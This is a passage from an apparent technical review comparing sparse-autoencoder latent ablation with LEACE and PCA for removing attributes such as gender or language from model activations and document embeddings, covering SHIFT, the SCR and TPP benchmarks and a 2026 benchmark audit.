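*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) comes closest to testing whether an SAE provides a better list of candidates to choose from. Its experiment used 600 labelled texts to pick one latent per class, then applied the same procedure to coordinates from a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix method that resembles PCA. The SVD coordinates detected the labels better. With 4,000 labelled texts, Karvonen and colleagues instead found that SAE latents beat principal components, and that the advantage was larger with five latents than with one. The two tests differ in their models, SAEs and tasks, so they don't establish which list is better in general.

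### From detecting an attribute to removing it

These experiments bear on erasure only indirectly, because a probe can ignore redundant latents that an edit would have to remove. A direction can also be good for detection but poor for removal, as the ordinary probe was in the CelebA experiment. In the discussion that Marks took part in, a commenter said that in an earlier project, probe directions classified well but didn't work for ablation, while the difference between class averages worked well for classification and steering. The report is informal, but it agrees with LEACE's theory.

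Marks also disputes what we can conclude about SAEs from the negative results. He thinks even an SAE that perfectly decomposed a model's activations might not produce better probes. The experiments test the hypothesis that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that a basis of the model's true concepts might give probes only a mild advantage.

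That is a fair defense of SAEs as a way to understand models, but it doesn't support the argument that they help when labels are few. If a short list of latents carries the attribute and a few labels are enough to identify it, a probe on those latents should also need fewer labels than a probe on the full activation. The lack of an average advantage suggests that these assumptions often fail. Either many latents share the attribute, or dense methods do better on real activations than in the illustration with equal noise in every direction. The second explanation is plausible because an L2 penalty favors high-variance directions, where many attributes may mostly lie.

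The published tests also leave a gap in the evidence on removal:

| Test | Task | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Detection | 2 to 1,024 |
| Wang and colleagues | Detection | 1 to 256 per class |
| *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* | Detection | 600 to choose latents |
| Karvonen and colleagues, SCR | Removal | 4,000 |
| Kiepura and colleagues | Removal | Training portions of corpora with 856 to 9,933 documents |

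Detection tests can also use large samples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes probes trained on up to 2,000 examples per class. Neither removal test in the table measures results with 20 or 50 labels.

With SCR's 2,000 texts per class, chance alone produces differences of up to about 0.13 standard deviations among 16,384 latents, a tenth of the figure for 20 texts per class. That many labels are enough to identify almost any latent that matters, so a low score mainly reflects how the dictionary divides up the attribute and how zero ablation removes it. With only a handful of labels, errors in choosing the latents would also lower the score.

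## Evidence from debiasing classifiers of occupations and reviews

Most of the evidence on deleting SAE latents to debias a classifier comes from SHIFT's experiment on professors and nurses and from SCR, a benchmark based on that experiment. In both, deleting latents chosen with labels made the classifier rely less on gender. But retraining the classifier on the same labelled data worked better, and neither test included LEACE.

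### SHIFT step by step

SHIFT begins with a classifier that someone has trained on biased data, here male professors and female nurses. Marks and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier, and keep the latents whose effect exceeds a threshold. The effect is the change in the classifier's loss on the correct profession if the latent were set to zero. Testing every latent separately would take too long, so they estimate the change from gradients at ten points between zero and the latent's actual activation.
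2. Read each remaining latent and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original biased data, using activations from the edited model.

The fourth step needs no new labels. It can work if the third step has removed most of the evidence about gender, because the classifier then has to learn from the remaining evidence, which is mainly about profession.

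The first step kept 67 latents in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma 2 2B, from SAEs at many places in each model. Marks and colleagues judged 55 and 43 of these irrelevant. In Pythia, for example, they ablated a latent that is active on female-related words in women's biographies and promotes words like "husband" and "née", but kept one that is active on "RN" and "nurse".

The table shows accuracy in percent on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

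| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Latents chosen by people (SHIFT) | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Latents chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
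| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT, then retraining on biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

### Labels instead of a reader

The fourth row is closest to supervised selection. Marks and colleagues call it the "feature skyline" because they meant it as a rough upper limit for the human choice. They ranked the latents that had passed step 1 by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data, then ablated the top 55 in Pythia and the top 43 in Gemma.

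Choosing latents with labels worked as well as human choice on profession in Pythia, and did 4.8 points better in Gemma. These results are weaker evidence about the two methods than they seem, because both methods had to choose mostly the same latents. In Gemma, any two sets of 43 latents from the same 46 share at least 40. In Pythia, even a random choice of 55 from the 67 would share about 45 with the human choice. Most of the selection had already happened in step 1, which makes the shortlist using only the biased profession labels. The random latents in the table had no effect, so they evidently came from outside the shortlist. A random choice within it would have been a more informative control.

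The worst-group figure of 62.9% for Pythia is also doubtful. For a male nurse or a female professor, the classifier's answer matches exactly one of the person's profession and gender. With four groups of equal size, average accuracy on these two groups equals profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50, which is 84.2% for the label-selected latents. If one of them were at 62.9%, the other would have to be above 100%. The same is true of the other two groups, which average 92.8%. The lowest possible worst-group figure is therefore 68.4%. The human choice's 13-point lead on this measure is probably too large, and there may be no lead.

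The same arithmetic helps explain the weak results in Gemma. After SHIFT without retraining, accuracy averages 74.5% across male nurses and female professors, and the worst group is at 50.0%, so the other group must be at 99%. A classifier that still relied on gender would do badly on both. This one seems to predict one profession too often instead. The label-selected latents show the same pattern, with 56.7% and 97.5%.

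Zero ablation could easily cause this. Suppose the deleted latents are active mainly on women and push the score towards "nurse". Deleting them lowers women's scores without raising men's, so the average score falls. The classifier's constant, fitted when those latents were present, is then too low, and some nurses are classified as professors. Retraining corrects the constant along with the weights, which may partly explain why it raises accuracy in Gemma from 76.0% to 95.0%. Replacing each latent's activation with its average would avoid the problem in a linear classifier applied directly to the edited layer. LEACE avoids it too, because it leaves the overall average activation unchanged.

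Ablating latents worked much better than ablating neurons. With the same labels, ablating neurons helped only modestly in Pythia and made the Gemma classifier worse. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender are also useful for predicting profession. This is good evidence for SAEs over neurons, but not for SAEs over LEACE, which doesn't work with individual neurons.

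The concept bottleneck is a simpler alternative that represents each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains the classifier on those 20 numbers. It needs no gender labels, but someone has to know which keywords suit the task. In Gemma, it beat both sets of latents by a wide margin unless SHIFT was followed by retraining.

### Retraining on the balanced data

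The latents were selected using balanced data with labels for both gender and profession. Anyone with such data can train a profession classifier on it directly, without an SAE. That classifier scored 93.0% in Pythia and 95.0% in Gemma, compared with 88.5% and 80.8% for the label-selected latents.

SHIFT with retraining is impressive because it matched these results without any balanced data. Marks and colleagues don't report what happens when latents are chosen with labels and the classifier is then retrained. The results would probably be similar, since the two lists of latents overlap so much, but they would only match what the same labels achieve directly.

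Editing is still useful when the balanced examples have gender labels but no profession labels, or when a classifier is already in use and its owner cannot retrain it. It may also help when several classifiers use the same activations. LEACE also suits all these cases because it needs only the gender labels.

### SCR turns SHIFT into a score

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT to compare SAEs. One version of their test replaces the human reader with a language model. The other ranks latents by their attribution to a gender probe, and they describe it as equivalent to the feature skyline. An important difference is that this version ranks all the latents in the dictionary, whereas Marks and colleagues ranked only those that had passed step 1.

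The score compares three classifiers on balanced data:

$$S = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

Here $A_{base}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{abl}$ is its accuracy after the deletion, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the property of interest. A score below 1 means the deletion did worse than direct training, which anyone with labels for that property can do. The highest average in Chanin's measurements on four published SAEs, given earlier, was 0.41.

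The best results on Pythia-70M are much higher. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment on professors and nurses with SAEs in different places:

| SAEs used for the deletion | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| 16 standard SAEs, at the embeddings and in layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Standard SAE at the embeddings only | 86% |
| Standard SAEs in layers 0–4 | 84% |
| Standard SAEs in layers 3–4 | 81% |
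| Standard SAEs in layers 3–4, on the vectors passed between layers only | 79% |
| One TopK SAE in layer 4 | 90% |

If direct training reaches 93%, as in the original experiment, 88% corresponds to a score of 0.85 and 90% to 0.91. A single SAE of a newer design did slightly better than 16 older ones. It also makes the edit much simpler, because all the deletions happen in the layer that the classifier reads.

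In a second test, the classifier has to identify the product category of an Amazon review, such as books or CDs and vinyl, after training on data in which category and sentiment are perfectly correlated. *SAEBench* averages results over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. Karvonen and colleagues left Pythia-70M out of the review test because its probes were poor at identifying the category.

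### Gemma, where the test removes profession

With Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that the biased classifier mainly learned profession. For professors and nurses, its answers matched profession 86% of the time and gender 64%. Removing gender could hardly improve such a classifier, so they ablated the latents for profession and measured gender accuracy. With the best SAE, gender accuracy rose to 83%, while profession accuracy fell to 65%. For architects and journalists, gender accuracy rose from 69% to 94%.

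*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) states explicitly that the test ablates gender latents if the biased classifier's initial accuracy is lower on profession than on gender, and profession latents otherwise.

This is reasonable for comparing SAEs, because a good dictionary should separate the two properties in either direction. But an SCR score on Gemma may be weak evidence about removing gender, because latents for hospitals and lecture halls might be easy to isolate even when gender is spread over hundreds of latents.

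Marks and colleagues got the opposite result with the same model and professions. Their Gemma classifier matched gender 81.9% of the time and profession only 67.7%. Differences in how the two groups trained their classifiers may explain this. Karvonen and colleagues found that a large batch size made the Gemma classifier almost ignore gender, which it predicted with less than 55% accuracy, and that a smaller batch size made it use both properties. They also chose pairs of classes for which the classifier reached at least 60% accuracy on each property. The bias in this benchmark therefore comes partly from training choices, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way might have much less bias to remove.

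### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs data with two labels per text, while TPP needs only one, such as profession, with several classes. TPP trains a probe for each class, deletes the latents that contribute most to one class's probe, and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted probe minus the average drop for the others. If deleting the latents for dentists lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 points and the other probes' accuracy by 2, the score is 0.23.

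TPP is closer than SCR to a test of erasure, because it measures whether a probe can still detect the class whose latents were deleted. The probe isn't retrained after the deletion, however, so a new one might recover more. Chanin measured TPP on the Gemma SAE with 16,000 latents and found 0.037 with 10 deletions, 0.220 with 100 and 0.400 with 500. A probe that falls from near 100% accuracy to chance on two equal classes loses about 50 points, so deleting 10 latents leaves most of the signal in place. Removing a profession from this SAE takes hundreds of deletions, far more than the 20 a person could comfortably review.

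### Which SAEs score best

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Matryoshka SAEs did best on SCR in Gemma 2 2B at the usual levels of sparsity. Hierarchical designs beat the others by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. The original ReLU design did worst on SCR, although it reached 88% in the SHIFT setting above.

The Matryoshka advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, a smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent professions and demographics less robustly. The advantage may also depend on some other feature of Gemma, and two models are too few to tell.

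As described earlier, SCR scores mostly fell as dictionaries grew. Both SCR and TPP scores showed the same pattern in published SAEs of up to a million latents, even though the larger SAEs reconstructed activations better and had latents that were easier to interpret. The largest available SAE is therefore not necessarily the best one for removing an attribute. SCR scores were best with a moderate number of active latents, while TPP scores were unexpectedly best with more than 400, far above the usual range.

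The SAE's training data may matter more than its size. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT on the biographies with SAEs specialised to capture rare concepts, and reported a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy over a general-purpose SAE. The additional latents accounted for some of the classifier's behavior that the general SAE had left in its reconstruction error, which deleting latents does not affect.

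### Deleting the words instead

Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the text is much simpler than SHIFT and matches it on the biographies. Critics who repeated the experiment did this, then trained a classifier on the biased data as before. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the classifier reached 93.7% on profession and 89.2% in the worst group, almost exactly the same as SHIFT with retraining. With layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, it reached only 86.5%.

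The critics also found that SHIFT itself depends heavily on individual words. Ten of the 55 ablated latents came from the SAE at the embeddings, where the model has not yet combined a word with its context. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% in the worst group, while ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The 86% in the table above for the embedding SAE alone is consistent with this. Marks and colleagues had noted that many of the latents affecting the classifier simply detect gendered pronouns or names.

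In his reply, Samuel Marks accepted the main criticism. He distinguished testing whether a method works as intended from testing whether it beats simpler methods. SHIFT passed the first test, which it could have failed if the ablations had left enough gender information for the retrained classifier to relearn the bias. It failed the second, which he thinks people often underrate. He also rejected the defense that SHIFT would still work where deleting words fails, since it might work here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words. He considered the results on Gemma and without embedding latents very weak evidence that SHIFT works more generally, and suggested the Amazon reviews as a better test.

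Reviews are a better test because no short list of words conveys sentiment the way "he" and "she" convey gender. A reviewer can write that a book "kept me up all night" or "put me to sleep". But a high SCR score on reviews would still need to be compared with the score of a simple method such as word deletion, which *SAEBench* does not include.

Marks mentioned one remaining advantage of SHIFT, that it can reveal a spurious correlation nobody had noticed. Supervised selection gives up this advantage.

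Deleting words doesn't erase gender either, since De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict it from the remaining text. The classifier improves because the strongest clues to gender are gone, which makes profession easier to learn.

The word-deletion result also suggests that LEACE should do well on this dataset. At the embedding layer, averaging over tokens makes each biography a weighted average of word vectors. Replacing "he" with "she" then shifts the average along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on how often the word appears. A linear edit suits this difference. The argument is weaker at later layers, which mix in context.

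### Chanin's audit of the benchmark

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six *SAEBench* measures, including SCR and TPP. The most direct test used synthetic activations, each a sum of directions from a known list of 16,384. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, with five designs and seven sparsity levels, and measured how closely each SAE's decoder directions matched the true ones. For SCR, one known direction served as the target and another as the spurious attribute.

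The correlation between SCR score and true quality fell from +0.65 at 10 deletions to −0.64 at 500, and was already negative at 50. Even at 10 deletions, a perfect dictionary ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation probably reversed because a good dictionary needs few deletions to remove one attribute, so most of the 500 deleted latents must represent something else.

Chanin then varied the synthetic data, for example by making the directions active more or less often. The correlation at 10 deletions ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. But each variation used only five newly trained SAEs, and rank correlations among five items vary a lot by chance.

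The audit also followed four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 deletions, SCR scores fell as training went on, which would mean less training gives a better SAE. With 10 deletions, they fell for two of the four. Small differences in score between SAEs were unreliable. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random seeds each, and with 5, 10 or 50 deletions, a different variant scored highest for each seed.

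One control favors SCR. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent had the wrong one, the score fell from 0.208 to about zero. This shows that the score does depend on pairing each latent's activation with its own direction. Some benchmarks that use only the encoder could not detect the shuffling.

These findings undermine SCR as a measure of SAE quality much more than as a record of how a particular classifier changed. If deleting latents raises accuracy on profession from 59% to 90%, the classifier has improved, whether or not the dictionary matches the model's true concepts. But the audit does weaken the hope that better SAEs will make label-selected latents better for debiasing, since a perfect dictionary was not the best one for the task on the synthetic data. The rankings of designs and dictionary sizes above need the same caution, although a margin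 of 30–40% is harder to attribute to noise than a small one.

Despite Chanin's advice to stop using SCR, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (August 2026) still treats a higher SCR score as the sign of a better SAE.

### LEACE is missing from these tests

Marks and colleagues cite LEACE as earlier work but do not run it, and the same is true of the 2024 paper that introduced SCR. The baseline in every *SAEBench* chart is PCA. Karvonen and colleagues fitted it on 200 million activations and treated each component as a latent. They then used labels to choose which components to delete, just as they did with latents.

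Comparing the SAE's dictionary with PCA is a useful test of whether SAE training gives a better list of directions than a standard method. But the SAE and PCA both limit the choice to a fixed list of directions and LEACE does not, so beating PCA does not show that latents beat LEACE. A literature search found no paper that adds LEACE to SHIFT's experiment or to SCR.

LEACE could easily be added by fitting it to the gender labels in the balanced training data, applying the biased profession classifier to the edited test activations, and computing the same score. LEACE would make the classifier's average output equal for women and men on the data used to fit it. For a fair comparison, the latents would need an edit that preserves the average activation, as LEACE does, or both methods would need the same retraining afterwards.

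Deleting latents can do better than LEACE if an SAE has latents that cleanly track gender. Suppose one latent counts "she" and another counts "her", both are always zero for men, and among women they vary independently around an average of 1. Zeroing both latents gives everyone (0, 0), which removes gender completely. With equal numbers of women and men, LEACE moves every man to (0.5, 0.5), but it moves a woman with the values (2, 0) to (1.5, −0.5). The two groups then have the same average, but only the women's values still vary. A nonlinear classifier could use that difference, and a biased classifier that weights the two latents unequally would still give women more variable scores.

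The low SCR scores on published SAEs suggest that real latents are usually less clean, but they do not show how well LEACE would do on the same classifiers. The closest available result is Belrose and colleagues' experiment on BERT, but it used all 28 professions and their natural correlation with gender, so its numbers cannot be compared with those for male professors and female nurses.

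## A direct comparison on document embeddings

Kiepura and colleagues ran the closest test to a direct comparison, but they edited document embeddings instead of a language model's activations. They mainly wanted to know how much one can remove without labels, but their controls include SAE latents ranked by the true labels and LEACE fitted to the same labels. LEACE left less linear leakage than the latents and gave better search results. The latents left less nonlinear leakage than LEACE, but a PCA-based edit that used neither labels nor an SAE left even less.

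### Court documents in three languages and from three sources

The attribute is a document's language or source, and the target is its subject matter. Two of the six corpora have the full set of controls. SwiLTra contains the headnotes of 2,784 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions, each in German, French and Italian. SCOTUS contains 7,506 summaries of US Supreme Court cases from LexisNexis, Wikipedia and the legal website Oyez. The main embedding model, multilingual E5-small, turns each document into 384 numbers.

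Kiepura and colleagues measure damage to the target by counting how often a document's ten nearest documents include its counterpart in another language or from another source. They report linear and nonlinear leakage as ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance. They fit every edit on half the documents and measure the results on the other half.

Their SAE has 3,072 latents, of which 32 are active on each document. They select 32 latents by mutual information and compute each embedding's coordinates along those latents' decoder directions. They then run LEACE with these coordinates in place of the labels, rather than setting the latents to zero. LEACE removes everything linearly correlated with the coordinates. The labels can affect only which latents are chosen.

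| Edit | SwiLTra: linear AUC | SwiLTra: nonlinear AUC | SwiLTra: found in top 10 | SCOTUS: linear AUC | SCOTUS: nonlinear AUC | SCOTUS: found in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.492 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.626 |
| LEACE on the labels | 0.577 | 0.923 | 0.969 | 0.615 | 0.880 | 0.800 |
| Latents ranked by labels, coordinates given to LEACE | 0.616 | 0.841 | 0.918 | 0.732 | 0.806 | 0.773 |
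| Random latents, coordinates given to LEACE | 0.630 | 0.842 | 0.909 | 0.742 | 0.814 | 0.772 |
| Latents ranked by clusters, activations given to LEACE | 0.812 | 0.901 | 0.933 | 0.862 | 0.896 | 0.768 |
| Latents ranked by clusters, projection off decoder directions | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.746 |
| PCA with the same displacement | 0.600 | 0.817 | 0.882 | 0.677 | 0.756 | 0.774 |

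On SwiLTra, search misses the counterpart 3.1% of the time after LEACE and 8.2% after the edit with label-ranked latents. On SCOTUS, the two methods differ less in search but more in linear leakage.

The other corpora show the same pattern, although there the researchers ranked the latents by unsupervised clusters instead of labels. LEACE had lower linear leakage in all seven main settings and better results on the target in all six where the researchers could measure them. The gap in leakage was widest for SCOTUS with another embedding model, MiniLM, where linear AUC was 0.611 after LEACE and 0.860 after the SAE edit. On a corpus of bills, executive orders and newspaper articles, the researchers clustered the documents and measured how well the clusters matched 21 policy topics. The score was 0.242 without an edit, 0.263 after the SAE edit and 0.352 after LEACE.

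### Why the labels hardly improve the ranking

Ranking the latents by true labels instead of clusters lowered linear AUC by only 0.001 on SwiLTra and 0.005 on SCOTUS. A small difference is expected on SwiLTra, where the clusters already matched the languages and so gave almost the same ranking. But random latents were also only slightly worse, and several rankings that used neither labels nor clusters did about as well.

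The small number of candidates is part of the reason. In the SwiLTra runs that Kiepura and colleagues checked, only 76 to 93 latents passed their firing-rate cutoff. Two random sets of 32 latents drawn from 85 share about 12 on average. When they trained an SAE with 64 active latents per document, nearly 1,500 latents passed the cutoff, and the penalty for choosing at random rose from 0.015 to 0.063. But the well-ranked latents did no better than before, and their linear AUC was still 0.611.

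The directions the SAE learned in training are still much better than arbitrary ones, though the labels added little to them. On SwiLTra, linear AUC was 0.819 with 32 random directions that did not come from the SAE and 0.630 with random latents.

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes a similar result in language models, where researchers tried to suppress personal data using a selected latent's decoder direction. In one test on a Llama model, the direction chosen for names clearly beat random directions in the activation space. But 14 of 20 other decoder directions drawn from the same SAE suppressed names more strongly than the chosen one. A selection rule can therefore beat random directions because of the SAE's dictionary, not because the rule selects good latents from it.

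### One set of latents, two very different edits

The choice of edit mattered far more than the choice of latents. With the same 32 latents on SwiLTra, a linear classifier had an AUC of 0.998 after projecting out the decoder directions and 0.616 after applying LEACE to the coordinates along those directions. The results differ because LEACE uses the covariance matrix and the projection does not.

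Let the columns of $D$ be the chosen decoder directions. The coordinates are $z = D^\top x$, and their covariance with the embedding is $\Sigma D$. Using this in the LEACE formula in place of the covariance with the labels gives

$$x' = x - \Sigma D\,(D^\top \Sigma D)^{-1} D^\top (x - \mu).$$

This linearly regresses the whole embedding on the 32 coordinates and subtracts the prediction. The earlier orthogonal projection has the same form, but without $\Sigma$ and $\mu$.

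Both edits make all 32 coordinates constant, but they leave different scores available to a new classifier. After the orthogonal projection, the classifier can use any score $v \cdot x$ whose weights are perpendicular to the decoder directions ($D^\top v = 0$). After the LEACE edit, it can use only scores that are uncorrelated with the coordinates ($D^\top \Sigma v = 0$). A score whose weights are perpendicular to all 32 directions can still be strongly correlated with the coordinates, because language affects so much of the embedding.

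Multiplying by $\Sigma$ also turns the directions towards the attribute. With two classes, the covariance splits into the variation within the classes, $\Sigma_w$, and the variation between them, so that

$$\Sigma d = \Sigma_w d + p(1-p)(\Delta \cdot d)\,\Delta.$$

If the gap $\Delta$ accounts for much of the variance, $\Sigma d$ points mostly along $\Delta$, even if $d$ is only partly aligned with it. This fits SwiLTra, where the first two principal components capture 99% of the subspace in which the embeddings covary with language. The edit performs one step of power iteration, a standard method that computes the leading principal components by repeatedly multiplying by $\Sigma$. That would explain why random latents work nearly as well as selected ones.

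The effect can be large, as in this two-dimensional example. Suppose two equally common languages differ by 5.66 along the first axis, and the standard deviation within each language is 1 in every direction. The total variances are then 9 and 1. Take a latent with decoder direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, which is only partly aligned with language. Multiplying $d$ by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ gives $(5.4, 0.8)$, which has a cosine of 0.99 with the language axis. If the values within each language are normally distributed, projecting off $d$ leaves an AUC of 0.999 for distinguishing the languages, while the LEACE edit based on the same $d$ leaves 0.72.

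Kiepura and colleagues checked this explanation by removing the span of $\Sigma D$ with an orthogonal projection. This gave the same linear AUC and search results as the LEACE edit on both corpora. The benefit therefore comes from which directions are removed, and the covariance matrix determines those directions at least as much as the SAE does.

Kiepura and colleagues also ran LEACE on the latents' activations instead of the coordinates, which is closer to zero ablation because zero ablation also works with activations. Linear AUC was much higher, at 0.812, probably because each latent is inactive on most documents. Its activation therefore covaries less with language than the coordinate does, since the coordinate has a value for every document. They did not test zero ablation itself, so their best SAE results come from an edit that SHIFT and SCR don't use.

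Projecting off the decoder directions raised the share of counterparts found on SwiLTra from 0.492 to 0.894, even though a classifier could still identify the language almost perfectly. Cosine similarity depends on how large the language gap is relative to other differences between documents, so shrinking the gap improves search, but a classifier can give more weight to whatever gap remains. The edit may therefore be good enough for someone who only wants better search results, even though it fails to erase language.

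### Nonlinear leakage and displacement

Nonlinear leakage is the only measure on which the latents did better than LEACE. With label-ranked latents, nonlinear AUC was 0.841 on SwiLTra and 0.806 on SCOTUS, compared with 0.923 and 0.880 for LEACE. Cluster-ranked latents also leaked less than LEACE in all nine comparisons on Swiss and US legal texts. For French and Italian headnotes, for example, their nonlinear AUC was 0.764, compared with 0.883 for LEACE.

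However, the SAE edit is much broader. On SwiLTra, it changes 32 dimensions of the embedding, while LEACE changes only two. A broader edit removes some of the differences between the classes that LEACE leaves, whether or not it targets the attribute precisely.

To separate aim from breadth, Kiepura and colleagues compared the SAE edit with a PCA edit of equal displacement. Displacement is the average squared distance the edit moves the embeddings, divided by their total variance:

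$$\nu = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - x_i' \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2}.$$

The SAE edit had a displacement of 0.36 on SwiLTra and 0.30 on SCOTUS. The researchers then removed leading principal components until the displacement was at least as large, which took 22 or 23 components. Removing them left a nonlinear AUC of 0.817 on SwiLTra and 0.756 on SCOTUS, both lower than the AUCs after the SAE edit.

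This suggests that the latents beat LEACE on nonlinear leakage because they remove more of the embedding. PCA probably does better still because it removes the directions with the most variance, where the classes also tend to differ greatly in shape.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports comparable figures for a two-valued attribute in 300-dimensional embeddings. A classifier recovered the attribute with 88.0% accuracy before any edit and 84.5% after LEACE, which removed one dimension. With the orthogonal projections proposed in the same paper, accuracy was 84.8% when they kept 200 dimensions and 75.8% when they kept 75. FaRM, which rewrites the embeddings with a trained neural network, reduced accuracy to 53.7%, with almost the same target accuracy as the projection that kept 75 dimensions. FaRM is therefore a better option than these linear edits when nonlinear leakage is the main concern.

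PCA had lower leakage, but it sometimes also lowered the target score. The next table compares PCA with cluster-ranked latents at equal displacement. The target score is the share of counterparts found in the top ten, except for the policy documents, where it measures how well clusters match topics.

| Corpus | Linear AUC, latents | Linear AUC, PCA | Target score, latents | Target score, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
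| SwiLTra | 0.616 | 0.600 | 0.914 | 0.882 |
| Swiss legislation | 0.674 | 0.665 | 0.939 | 0.926 |
| News in four languages | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| Policy documents | 0.713 | 0.687 | 0.284 | 0.215 |
| SCOTUS | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| SCOTUS, MiniLM embeddings | 0.840 | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.735 |

PCA had lower linear leakage on every corpus, although the difference on the news articles could be due to chance. It did more damage on SwiLTra, the legislation and the policy documents. On the policy documents, its score was lower than with no edit. So the SAE directions are somewhat more selective than principal components on some corpora. LEACE on the labels had better target scores than both in every row.

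Broad edits also do some harm outside the corpus used to fit them. When Kiepura and colleagues applied their edits unchanged to five other legal search tasks, the SAE edit lowered the average ranking score, nDCG@10, by 0.007 to 0.020, and PCA with equal displacement lowered it by 0.006 to 0.017. Edits of only a few dimensions generally had small effects.

### What might change with fewer labels

The study used all the labels in the training half, about 4,200 on SwiLTra, and the embeddings have only 384 dimensions, both of which help LEACE. Even in the smallest corpus, of 856 news articles, LEACE had nearly 700 labelled documents for each fit, and it still beat the latents, with a linear AUC of 0.649 compared with 0.699.

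The order might well reverse with 50 labels. On the German and French headnotes alone, the AUC before editing was 0.999, which corresponds to a gap of about 4.4 standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed. With 25 labels per language, the earlier approximation for errors in the estimated gap implies that the best possible linear classifier would still have an AUC of about 0.99 after LEACE. A classifier trained on data would do somewhat worse. The cluster-ranked latents, chosen without any labels, left a linear AUC of 0.625 in this setting.

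But this wouldn't show that the SAE was needed. In the same setting, two methods that don't require attribute labels left 0.632 (removing only the first principal component) and 0.600 (giving LEACE the cluster numbers as labels). The SAE looks better than clustering where the clusters don't match the attribute. With seven of the ten embedding models, clustering failed to separate Oyez from LexisNexis summaries, and LEACE on the clusters lowered linear AUC by at most 0.002, while the SAE edit lowered it by 0.127 to 0.204. However, in the one comparison of this kind, SCOTUS with MiniLM, PCA with equal displacement again left less linear leakage than the SAE.

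The SAE was also at a disadvantage because Kiepura and colleagues trained it only on the documents in the training half. On SwiLTra, it had to learn 3,072 latents from about 4,200 embeddings. An SAE trained on far more unlabelled data might have cleaner latents for language. The researchers also edited only finished embeddings, not a layer inside a language model, and did not test attributes like gender, which are usually much weaker signals than language.

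### LEACE on archives with known sources

Document collections often have plentiful labels, because an archive usually records each document's language and source. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used such records to fit LEACE to ten embedding models. Yu Fan and Elliott Ash worked on both this study and the one by Kiepura and colleagues, so the results are not fully independent.

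The gains were often large. When searching for the Italian version of a German headnote, or the reverse, the largest E5 model ranked the right document first 17.5% of the time before LEACE and 82.6% after. When matching LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries of the same Supreme Court case, the smallest E5 model's rate rose from 17.6% to 35.3%. Clusters of policy documents also matched their topics better after LEACE, with every model and every combination of sources. Fan and colleagues applied LEACE to the same documents they had used to fit it. This works for cleaning up a fixed archive, but it is an easier test than applying LEACE to new documents.

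Fan and colleagues also tried removing the first principal component instead. This sometimes beat LEACE, especially with E5 models, but with some models it was worse than no edit. It also sharply reduced performance when applied unchanged to five legal search tasks, while LEACE changed most scores by less than 0.01. Kiepura and colleagues found only small effects from their low-rank PCA edits on the same kind of task. The results may differ because their PCA edit keeps the average embedding in place.

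Using LEACE to remove the source did not improve search on English news articles, which came from dozens of sources, many with only a handful of articles each. This is what one would expect with too few labels per class. Fan and colleagues also tried generating attributes automatically, which brought no measurable improvement, and suggested SAEs for future work. They note that an earlier study by Huang and colleagues had mixed results with LEACE in multilingual search, possibly because it matched short queries to documents instead of documents to each other.

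### LangSAE and the language of search results

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used an SAE for that harder task in *LANGSAE EDITING*. In a collection covering ten languages, a question in Chinese tends to retrieve Chinese passages, even when passages in other languages answer it. They trained an SAE with 262,144 latents on embeddings of about 96 million text segments, so they had plenty of unlabelled data.

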